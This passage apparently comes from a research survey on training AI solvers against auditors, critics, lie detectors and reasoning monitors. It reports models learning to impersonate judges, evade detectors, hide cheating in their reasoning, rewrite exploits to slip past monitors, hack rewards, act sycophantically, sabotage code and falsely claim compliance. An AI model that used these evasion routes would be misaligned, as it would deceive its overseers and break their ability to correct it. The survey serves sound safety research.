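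In a final experiment, the solver received the auditor's feedback and could revise its program. With the adaptive pair, revision changed 45 responses, fixing 10 wrong programs and breaking 13 correct ones. With the fixed-binary pair, it fixed 15 and broke 4. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a supporting result and make no strong claim for it. Still, the fixed-binary auditor, which always had a reason to write a test, seems to have given more useful feedback. Evidently, a pair can have a better principal value but an auditor whose feedback is less useful for repairs.

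### The reliable check behind the rewards

The auditor's challenges affected both models' rewards, but the sandbox tested every program, so the principal could find out whether a program was correct without a challenge.

The experiment therefore could not show whether a solver stays honest when only a small share of its work is audited. It also had few wrong verdicts, except where the reference tests missed bugs.

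The reader who questioned the baseline also had a broader objection. He argued that if a developer has a check known to be good, many existing alignment methods already work well, and the developer only has to design a training system that scores well on that check. The hard case, in his view, is getting good behaviour where nobody can check it. The developer then has to think about how a model generalises beyond its training, or about what people call its moral character, and rewards based on verdicts do not remove that problem.

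Hazan answered that he did not mean to dismiss other methods. He claimed that interaction between agents provides a training signal that developers have not used so far, and compared the idea to Becker's model of crime, which he thinks does not contradict other ways of understanding crime. This is a fair defence of studying incentives, but it does not address the objection about the check. In the same discussion, he had described a version in which the final verdict may be noisy and the auditor is occasionally checked for missed faults. The paper's theory covers both features, but the experiment includes neither.

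Researchers could run a more demanding test in the coding setting with little extra setup. They could let sandbox results affect the rewards only when the auditor issues a challenge or a random draw selects the program, and use the full set of tests only to measure how both models behave. They could then reverse a known fraction of the verdicts to see how much error the training can tolerate.

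## Experiments in which the checker also learns

Under the fixed default profile, the auditor in the coding experiment stopped challenging programs while more than half of them were wrong. Other researchers have trained a solver and a checker together under a fixed reward rule, and their checkers remained active. Those checkers all had to respond to every piece of work, and none was penalized for doing so.

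### Prover-verifier games

In complexity theory, a proof can be an exchange between a powerful but untrusted prover and a trusted verifier with limited abilities. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this exchange into a training game for two neural networks. The prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier reads it and answers. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and tries to fool it when the true answer is no.

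The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover does, and half the true answers are yes. The prover then does better by sending noise than by revealing the truth. If its messages reveal nothing, the verifier says yes with probability 50% every time, and the prover's logarithmic loss is about 0.69 per question. If its messages reveal the truth, the verifier might say yes with probability 99% on half the questions and 1% on the rest, which raises the prover's average loss to about 2.3.

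This problem disappears when the verifier commits to its strategy first, before it sees the question. Anil and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this version uses a reliable way of checking, if the verifier is capable of one. When both sides choose at the same time, reliable checking is still an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover. Moving first helps the verifier for much the same reason that a fixed audit rate helps a principal.

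In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a small image but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, or of the most convincing patch when the image had no plus of the right colour. The researchers then froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted all the true claims and rejected the false ones, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (The results tables call this second measure precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision. The text also calls it specificity, which fits.)

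#### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the game at OpenAI with language models and grade-school maths problems. A small verifier learned from labelled examples to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A much larger model acted as either a helpful or a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

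Kirchner and colleagues compared three reward rules for the provers:

- The main rule gave −1 to any solution that the verifier scored below the batch average. A solution above the average earned its margin over the average if it suited the prover's role, and lost that margin if it didn't.
- A second rule put the role first. A solution that suited the role earned the verifier's score, and any other solution received −2.
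- A third rule had no roles and rewarded only the verifier's score.

Under the main rule, the sneaky prover needed more training each round to find convincing errors. Under the second, it did not consistently need more, perhaps because the two provers developed different styles that the verifier could tell apart without checking the maths. Under the third, accuracy often collapsed below 20% as the prover learned to exploit the verifier, though this generally took longer to happen in later rounds.

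The researchers also measured *legibility*, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. A prover rewarded only for correct answers became the most accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than they judged the original model's. The helpful prover ended up less accurate than the prover rewarded only for correctness but clearly more accurate than the original model, and contractors could check its solutions about as well as the original model's. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy gap between the two provers a "legibility tax".

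Each round, the verifier restarted from the same initial model and trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, including some from earlier sneaky provers, so it never ran short of errors to find. The sneaky prover supplied errors, as Rahman's planted violations did. The method needs a known answer for every training problem, and it worked only for some sizes of verifier. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute worked well. One ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round.

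### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Few principals have a known answer for every task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the true answers only to measure the results, not to set rewards. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model acting as judge supplies the reward. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were right. The judge did not learn during training.

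In the debate version, the solver's model also acted as a critic, which read each solution and wrote a short critique for the judge. The judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If the solver got six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% in a comparison run that rewarded true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap. The runs with and without the critic differed more after the peak. With the judge alone, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while reward kept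 rising. With the critic, the solver did not learn this impersonation, and accuracy held up.

The critic may not be the only cause of that stability. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch for solutions. Both changes slow everything the solver learns, including how to mislead the judge. A judge-only run at the lower rate would show how much the critic added. They also report a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge in the appendix that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

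#### What the critic learned to do

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, and instructing it to attack led to the same behaviour. The rewards explain this. If the critic concedes that a solution is correct, the judge will probably vote for the solver every time and the critic earns nothing. If it quibbles about the problem's wording and wins one vote in eight, it earns 0.125, and it isn't penalised if it wins none.

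In the notation of the audit game, r_fp and r_audit are both zero, so challenging good work never scores worse than letting it pass. The game then has a stable outcome in which the auditor challenges everything and the solver behaves well. The training results are consistent with this, since win rates between solvers and critics from nearby checkpoints settled about 40% of the way through training, without clear cycles.

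A critic that challenges everything is useful only if the judge can recognise its bad arguments. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured length. Penalising critiques that exceeded limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but such limits leave the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

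The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver write a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached with a critique alone, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

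Training the critic does seem to matter. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn gave results no better than the judge alone.

#### Rewarding a critic for the truth

Kenton and colleagues then trained the critic by itself, on solutions from a frozen solver, and this time used the true answers in its reward. They tried two rewards:

- The critic earned reward for classifying each solution correctly, so a false alarm cost as much as a missed error. It learned to do this reasonably well.
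- The critic earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. It improved only slowly.

The model could evidently detect many of the errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its verdict. An auditor rewarded according to such a judge's verdicts could therefore learn much less about finding faults than it is capable of learning.

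### A coder and a test-writer

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models much like that of Agarwal and colleagues, also from the Qwen2.5 family. One model writes a function. The other reads it and writes exactly five tests, each with an input and a predicted output. The system then runs a reference solution on each input and replaces any wrong prediction with the correct output, so that a mistaken prediction cannot make a correct program fail.

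The coder's reward is the share of tests it passes. The test-writer's reward is

α × V + (1 − α) × D,

where V is the share of its tests that are valid, meaning that they run, don't repeat one another and predict the right output. D measures difficulty. At first it is simply the share of tests that the code fails. Once the system has stored tests that earlier programs failed, D depends on whether the new tests are harder than the stored ones.

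With α at 0.5, the value used in the main runs, five valid tests of a flawless program earn a reward of 0.5 under the simpler form of D, or zero if all five predictions are wrong. Accurate checking of good work therefore earns half the maximum reward, whereas the auditor in the running example loses 1.1 by auditing good work.

Wang and colleagues used their smallest model to test different values of α, the weight that sets the penalty for a false alarm. They scored the test-writer by multiplying its test accuracy by the share of deliberately altered programs that its tests exposed. The score was 7.14 at an α of 0.5. At an α of 0, wrong predictions were not penalized, training became unstable and the score fell to 3.94. At an α of 1, the test-writer received no extra reward for finding bugs and settled on trivial tests.

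The coder's results, averaged over three programming benchmarks, were as follows.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained on human-written tests | Trained with the test-writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

The test-writer roughly matched human-written tests, which is useful where such tests are scarce, but an advantage of a point or less could easily be noise. It is also unclear how much the coder gained from training against a test-writer that kept learning. A new 1.5-billion-parameter coder trained on a fixed set of the trained test-writer's tests scored 56.75%, almost the same as the 56.95% from joint training.

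Seeing the code helped the test-writer. When it could not see the code, the small coder's average fell to 55.0%. Wang and colleagues used two separate models because they expected a single model that could see its own code to write easy tests for itself. Their rewards would encourage this. In the simpler case, the two rewards add up to 0.5 + 0.5 × V + 0.5 × the pass rate, so easier tests raise the total. In the debate experiment, the total was always 1, apart from penalties for length and format, so the shared model had almost nothing to gain from collusion. Wang and colleagues did not test their prediction directly, since their single-model baseline could not see the code when it wrote the tests.

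The arrangement depends on the reference solution. Even after training, the largest test-writer was only about 37% accurate on a separate benchmark. If a developer used its tests to reward the coder without correcting them first, many correct programs would fail.

### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

For the many tasks that have no reference solution, developers often score answers with a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences. Solvers learn to exploit its flaws. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor in two stages to detect this exploitation.

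In the first stage, a model called the hacker receives the reward model's score minus a penalty, which is larger when the auditor gives the answer a lower probability, A, of being genuine. The auditor is a small classifier that estimates A from the reward model's internal activations. It learns from labelled examples, and its training loss penalises both missed exploits and false alarms.

The genuine examples are answers that people preferred and that pass a task-specific check. The labels for exploits are less certain. An answer from the hacker counts as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer and its activations differ from a rejected answer's in an unusual direction. Labels from this rule of thumb did about as well as labels based on the task-specific checks.

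In the second stage, the auditor is frozen and a new solver trains on the reward

R × A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets the severity. With γ at 2, an answer that the auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%. The formula works as a penalty only if R is positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. *Sycophancy* here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

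| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Reward model and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the hacker's answers and used it without an auditor. This reduced sycophancy to 43.1% and gaming to 32.3%, so using the auditor helped more than retraining on the hacker's answers alone.

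The auditor's accuracy is uncertain. For this model, the paper lists false-positive and false-negative rates between 4% and 9%. Elsewhere it reports an average AUC of 0.82, meaning that the auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time. Error rates that low would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so they must come from a different, easier test.

Even the lower error rates could become a problem as the solver improves. Suppose the auditor errs 6% of the time in each direction. When 57% of programs game the tests, about one flag in twenty is a false alarm, but when only 4% do, about three in five are. A falsely flagged answer loses most of its reward, and the frozen auditor cannot learn from its mistakes.

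### Why these checkers stayed active

| Experiment | What the solver is rewarded for | What the checker is rewarded for | Source of truth | Does a false alarm cost the checker? | Did checking stay active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game, 2021 | A "yes" from the verifier | The right answer | True labels | Yes | Yes |
| Prover-verifier game, 2024 | Convincing solutions, correct or wrong depending on role | Scoring correct solutions above wrong ones | True labels | Yes | Yes, and the verifier became harder to fool |
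| Debate | The judge's votes | The votes the solver loses | A weaker, frozen judge | No | Yes, but the critic rarely conceded |
| Coder and test-writer | Tests passed | Valid tests and tests the code fails | A reference solution | Yes | Yes, with five tests per response |
| Adversarial reward auditing | The reward model's score, less a penalty for suspicion | Telling genuine answers from exploits | Human preferences, task checks and a rule of thumb | Yes, while it learns | Yes, though it stops learning in the second stage |

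A fixed reward rule evidently doesn't necessarily make the checker go silent. In the coding experiment, the auditor could safely decline to challenge under the fixed default profile, but none of the checkers in the table could decline. In four of the five experiments, the checker was also rewarded for recognising good work, so it could still earn rewards when the solver improved.

To reward a checker for clearing good work, the principal must know which work is good. Only the debate experiment trained its checker without any of this information, and its critic learned to object to almost everything. The random review that Agarwal and colleagues propose could supply true labels for a sample of the work, but none of these experiments tried it.

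The experiments also leave out the cost of checking. When r_audit and r_fp are zero, as in the debate, the equilibrium formula gives a share of bad work of zero, so good behaviour never conflicts with the incentive to audit. These results therefore don't show that fixed rewards would keep an auditor active if each challenge required an expensive expert.

Several of the researchers adjusted the data during training, but not the rewards. Kirchner and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions, Wang and colleagues stored the tests that programs had failed, and Beigi and colleagues stored exploits that the auditor had missed. Each method keeps the checker supplied with difficult cases after the solver has improved, and a developer could try it before building a controller that changes the rewards.

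## Experiments that penalise what a fixed detector finds

A simpler arrangement is to build a detector once, freeze it, and penalise the solver whenever the detector flags its work. The solver may then stop misbehaving, or keep misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Flags become rare in both cases, so a developer who watches only the flags cannot tell which has happened.

### Training with a lie detector

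Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured which of the two happens. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. In each one, a user asks about background facts that the assistant has been given, and there are two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the assistant's log records a breach of company policy.

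The experiment assumes two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers do not notice the lies and prefer them to the truth, while expensive reviewers recognise lies and reject them. The detector, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, decides which answers go to the expensive reviewers. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and simulated the reviewers with a formula based on three rewards:

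- A truthful answer earns 1.
- A lie that the detector misses earns 2.
- A lie that the detector catches earns −1.

In the notation of the audit game, the temptation is 1 and the penalty gap is 3. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, so honesty should win whenever t is above one third. (The formula converts these rewards into the chance that a reviewer prefers each answer. The paper puts that chance at 5% for a caught lie, but the stated rewards imply 12%.)

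They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, in two ways. Under GRPO, a reward model trained on the simulated preferences scored the answers Llama generated. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses only the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset, so Llama generates no answers during training. These are three of the resulting models.

| Training method | Detector's true-positive rate | Lies after training |
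|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, lying increased abruptly once the detector's true-positive rate fell below about 70%, and the model then lied in answer to the great majority of questions. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers.

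The GRPO result contradicts the one-third calculation. With a true-positive rate of 57%, lies from the dataset would earn 0.29 points on average, compared with 1 point for honesty. But the trained model told lies that the detector nearly always missed, so its lies earned close to 2 points on average.

Exploration helps to explain the difference between the methods. GRPO compares eight answers to the same question, which directly reveals which lies score well, whereas DPO learns from only one pair per question. Giving the reward model better information made honesty harder to achieve. When Cundy and Gleave trained it on the exact reward for each answer instead of on pairwise preferences, the policy became honest only when the detector's true-positive rate was above about 75%. With pairwise preferences, they put the threshold at about 60% in that comparison and at 70–75% elsewhere.

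The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original, also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The penalty helped because the original model rarely lied. It would not help with a solver that already misbehaved before training.

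Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising flagged answers without an expensive review. In a typical set-up this saves 48,600 reviews, but it also penalises some truthful answers. The preliminary results were similar at most true-positive rates, but lying increased again above 90%. False alarms are common at that level, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that the reward model learned more from them about what the detector responds to.

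### How a catch rate can fall from 90% to 30%

The noisy-verdict formula from the theory of the audit game treats detection rates as constant. In these experiments, the detector's parameters stay the same but its true-positive rate changes, because training changes the work it examines.

Suppose a detector reads every piece of work and wrongly flags 10% of good work. With the running example's penalty gap of 2 and temptation of 0.5, and a solver that makes no accidental errors,

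solver's margin = (true-positive rate − 0.1) × 2 − 0.5.

At a true-positive rate of 0.9, the margin is 1.1, so the penalty easily deters bad work. At 0.3, the margin is −0.1, so bad work earns slightly more than good work. The two earn the same at a rate of 0.35.

The true-positive rate can fall that far even though bad work earns less than good work on average until the rate reaches 0.35, because the rate is an average over different kinds of bad work. Suppose that 90% of the solver's bad work is conspicuous, and the detector catches about 97% of it. The other 10% is inconspicuous, and the detector catches 30% of that. The overall rate is then 0.9, and bad work earns −0.3 on average, against 0.8 for good work. But the inconspicuous kind earns an average of 0.9, more than good work, from the start of training.

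The table follows this solver under the replicator dynamics, starting from half good work and half bad. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Training time | Good work | Share of bad work that the detector catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 56% |
| 5 | 86% | 31% |
| 23 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 15% | 30% |

The penalty first removes the conspicuous bad work, so the solver improves for a while. By time 5, nearly all the remaining bad work is inconspicuous, and it slowly displaces the good work. A developer who stopped at time 5 would report a success, and one who measured the detector only before training would expect it to last.

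Widening the penalty gap to just over 2.5 would restore deterrence at a rate of 0.3. But if some kind of bad work is flagged no more often than good work, no penalty is large enough to deter it. A principal therefore needs to know the true-positive rate for the kind of bad work the detector misses most often, which a test set of typical bad work does not measure.

### Random errors and errors a solver can learn

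In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) separated a detector's accuracy from the pattern of its errors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it score full marks without solving anything. They ran each set-up ten times. Some runs penalised whatever was flagged by a real detector, either a probe of the model's activations or a second language model acting as judge. Others used a simulated detector, which reversed the true label at random in a fixed share of cases.

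Most runs with the standard probe or judge still ended with the solver exploiting the loophole. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the real detectors or better, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Because a simulated detector's errors are random, the solver can't learn to exploit them, so the catch rate stays where it started.

Whether the penalty favours honest attempts still depends on the detector's accuracy. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with the 90% detector, exploiting the loophole earns a reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. The same calculation for the 70% detector gives 1.4 for the exploit and 0.65 for the honest attempt, because that detector misses more exploits and wrongly penalises more honest work. The two rewards are equal at an accuracy of about 82%.

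Random review by a reliable checker has the same advantage, because the solver cannot predict which work will be reviewed. In the worked example, with a true-positive rate of 0.3, the principal would have to review just over 7% of the unflagged work to restore deterrence. If the detector stopped catching anything, that share would rise to 35%.

Random review alone is expensive when misbehaviour is rare, so a developer would want a detector. Suppose that 5% of answers in the DolusChat setting are lies, and that the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers. Leaving aside the labels needed to train the detector, reviewing everything it flags means reviewing about 5% of answers, and the average lie then earns −0.4. Reviewing the same number of answers at random would leave the average lie earning 1.85, far more than a truthful answer.

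#### What changes a detector's accuracy

Wong and colleagues compared four judges that were about equally accurate before training. The more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Training against one judge also made others less accurate. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for that judge and by between 30% and 34% for three judges not used in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for evasion, but Wong and colleagues' results suggest that such a monitor can miss much of what the training monitor misses, at least when both are language models reading the same text.

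In another environment, the model wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of fabrications in the probe's training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. The probe may have transferred badly because its training examples came from other sources, or the model may have learned to evade it. Either cause would have the same effect on deterrence.

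In the programming environment, models exploited the loophole less when the detector accounted for more of the reward, while light or infrequent penalties had little effect. But probe readings also tended to become less reliable as the detector's share of the reward grew. With the graded form of the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

Two gentler changes helped. Dropping flagged responses from training, instead of penalising them, kept the probe's readings stable, although some runs still exploited the loophole. Using easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs that exploited it from 100% to 60%. In the terms of the audit game, easier problems lower the temptation, because a solver that can earn the reward honestly gains less by cheating. Wong and colleagues report that a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems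 together reduced fabricated biographies by 86%, compared with 9% for the best version with a probe.

*Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to filter training examples to discourage "theatrical" reasoning, which a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. On a set of programming problems, theatrical reasoning became less common after training, and the frozen probe still ranked every theatrical response above every faithful one. This is good evidence that the reduction was real, but it does not establish that the probe's catch rate stayed constant. If all the scores fell together, the ranking would stay perfect while a fixed threshold caught fewer cases.

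### Penalising flagged reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it can often spot misbehaviour that the answer doesn't show. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's reward when such a monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The finding, as summarised in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), was that this kind of training can leave the misbehaviour in place and make it harder to see in the reasoning.

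That experiment ran on a developer's internal systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* has since reproduced the effect with open models in two environments. Anwar and colleagues give figures for their own example, in which they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to pass the programming tests it could see while a monitor read its reasoning. They then tried to repair the damage. The middle row of the table shows the repair without a safeguard that limits how far the model's answers can change.

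| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass hidden tests | Cheating that the monitor catches | Honest work that it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training against the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired, no safeguard | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired, with safeguard | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The first row is an extreme case because the researchers picked a version of the model that often cheated and concealed it. The monitor flags honest work twice as often as cheating, so any penalty for being flagged would favour cheating instead of deterring it.

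The repair uses no monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. A piece of reasoning earns reward if it makes its own answer more probable than the reasoning from the other attempts does. This favours reasoning that carries information about what the model is about to do. With the repair, the share of all programs that cheat undetected by the monitor falls from about 85% to about 17%. Most of this drop comes from the model cheating less, and the monitor still misses more than half of the remaining cheating.

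Some developers keep the monitor's judgement out of the reward for this reason, but models can still learn to obscure their reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite work in which rewards on the final output alone had this effect, including on tasks the models had not trained on. They also studied a customer-support model that had only read documents about a monitor and the threat of shutdown. It denied known product defects in 55.6% of cases, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them.

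If training changes what the reasoning reveals, the weak monitor in Bergemann and colleagues' theoretical example may no longer have the information that the mechanism needs.

### A separate reward for confessing

A penalty for being caught gives the solver a reason to conceal what it did. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that reason in OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The model writes a *confession* after its main answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

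In the running example, with a 25% audit rate, a solver that does bad work and doesn't report it earns 1.0 on average. If a confession counted as a catch, confessing would earn −0.5 for certain, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed 1.5 to make confessing the better choice. When the honesty reward is separate from the task reward, even a small one is enough, because the solver keeps whatever it earned from the task.

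Confessions do not deter cheating, because a solver can earn reward for cheating and then more for admitting it. A developer who later used the confessions to reduce the task reward would restore the incentive to hide cheating. Confessions are better suited to estimating how much bad work other checks have missed.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5-Thinking this way in OpenAI's ordinary training environments, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks that tend to produce misbehaviour, such as exploiting a grader or inventing facts. The original model already confessed fairly well, and training improved its confessions somewhat. In a separate experiment, the task reward came from a weak grader, which the model learned to fool. The grader recognised about half of the faulty answers at first. As training went on, it recognised a smaller share, while the model admitted to a growing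 share that approached 100%.

That is the opposite of the falling catch rate in the worked example, and the most promising result in the paper. However, the experiment had no control run with the same task rewards but no confession training, so it is unclear how much the confession reward contributed.

It is also unclear whether training made the model more honest or just more thorough. Joglekar and colleagues found no deliberate omissions in the failures they examined, where the model seemed confused or the instructions were ambiguous. A later check of the model as it was before confession training found none either. A stronger test would start with a model that lies in its confessions. Even then, a confession could cover only the faults that the model recognises.

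#### Other ways to train self-reports

In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li and colleagues tested models under more pressure to lie. They trained models on short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, falsely half of the time, and then says truthfully whether it lied. They then tested the models on tasks with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the habit of admitting factual errors carried over to admitting hidden objectives. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in 2026 that the method also led models to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training data.

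Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model could learn never to lie in a marked section of its output. None of their attempts did better than training the model to be more honest in ordinary conversation, which raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings. This casts some doubt on whether a separate reward is enough to create a separate standard of honesty. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in added parameters that are switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter cannot change the main answers.

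Asking a model for a separate report may achieve little unless it is also trained to report honestly. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) requested a structured self-report in the same response as the answer and found that it mirrored the answer's prose. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what agents wrote in their final reports after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 cases, while two other models never did so. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 cases, while each of the other six disclosed most of theirs. A principal that relied on voluntary reports would learn least about the models that broke the rules most often.

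## Reports from production training

Developers' reports describe far larger training runs than those in these experiments, but in less detail. Developers keep their reward tables private and rarely repeat a run with one reward changed, so their reports can show that a behaviour appeared during training, but seldom which reward produced it.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closest to a controlled experiment on production training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat for reward in those environments.

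The model also began to misbehave in ways that the coding rewards did not directly encourage. It cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to share its developer's aims and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. In the toy version of the audit game, a missed fault leaves the principal with one piece of bad work, but a silent failure during training could do much more harm if cheating leads to other misbehavior in this way.

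Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Three countermeasures were effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, which is called *inoculation prompting*. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other misbehaviour.

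Penalizing detected cheating is one way to prevent it, but if the penalty only moves the cheating to places the detector misses, the undetected cheating could presumably still spread. Inoculation prompting avoids that problem but can confuse an auditor. When Anthropic tested the monitor it uses during training, the monitor missed one form of cheating because an inoculation prompt had described it as allowed.

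### Penalties and monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a test of a monitor for cheating. For about 90% of the forms of cheating tested, the monitor's detection rate was high enough that Anthropic would have rated the cheating a severe problem had it emerged in training. The monitor was unreliable at detecting some forms that look much like honest work, such as doing only the graded part of a task or stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it.

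Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of cheating that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1–60%, but every form of cheating stayed above the threshold for a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this condition unrealistically hard because it does not train models against the monitor, but the result suggests a risk for developers who do.

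Anthropic's stated policy is to keep the results of its training monitors, alignment audits and deployment monitors out of the reward. When one of them reveals a problem, staff look for the cause, build a simple test for it and write separate training data, so the monitors and audits influence training only indirectly.

After early internal use revealed problems, Anthropic added training environments that provoke and penalise actions such as taking unauthorised privileges or deleting things to get around an obstacle. According to Anthropic, these environments give no reward for completing the task, so the model gains nothing by hiding the misbehaviour better.

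Here the developer has removed most of the temptation, which the principal in the audit game cannot control. But ordinary tasks still reward completion, so the good behaviour has to carry over to settings where the temptation remains.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Penalising flagged reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions, so some developers try to keep the model's reasoning, or *chain of thought*, away from the graders that set rewards. OpenAI states this rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) and Anthropic has a similar one, but both companies have accidentally broken their own rule.

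At Anthropic, a technical error let the reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%. The error may have contributed to this rise, but Mythos Preview was also more capable than its predecessors, and Anthropic had no version trained without the error for comparison.

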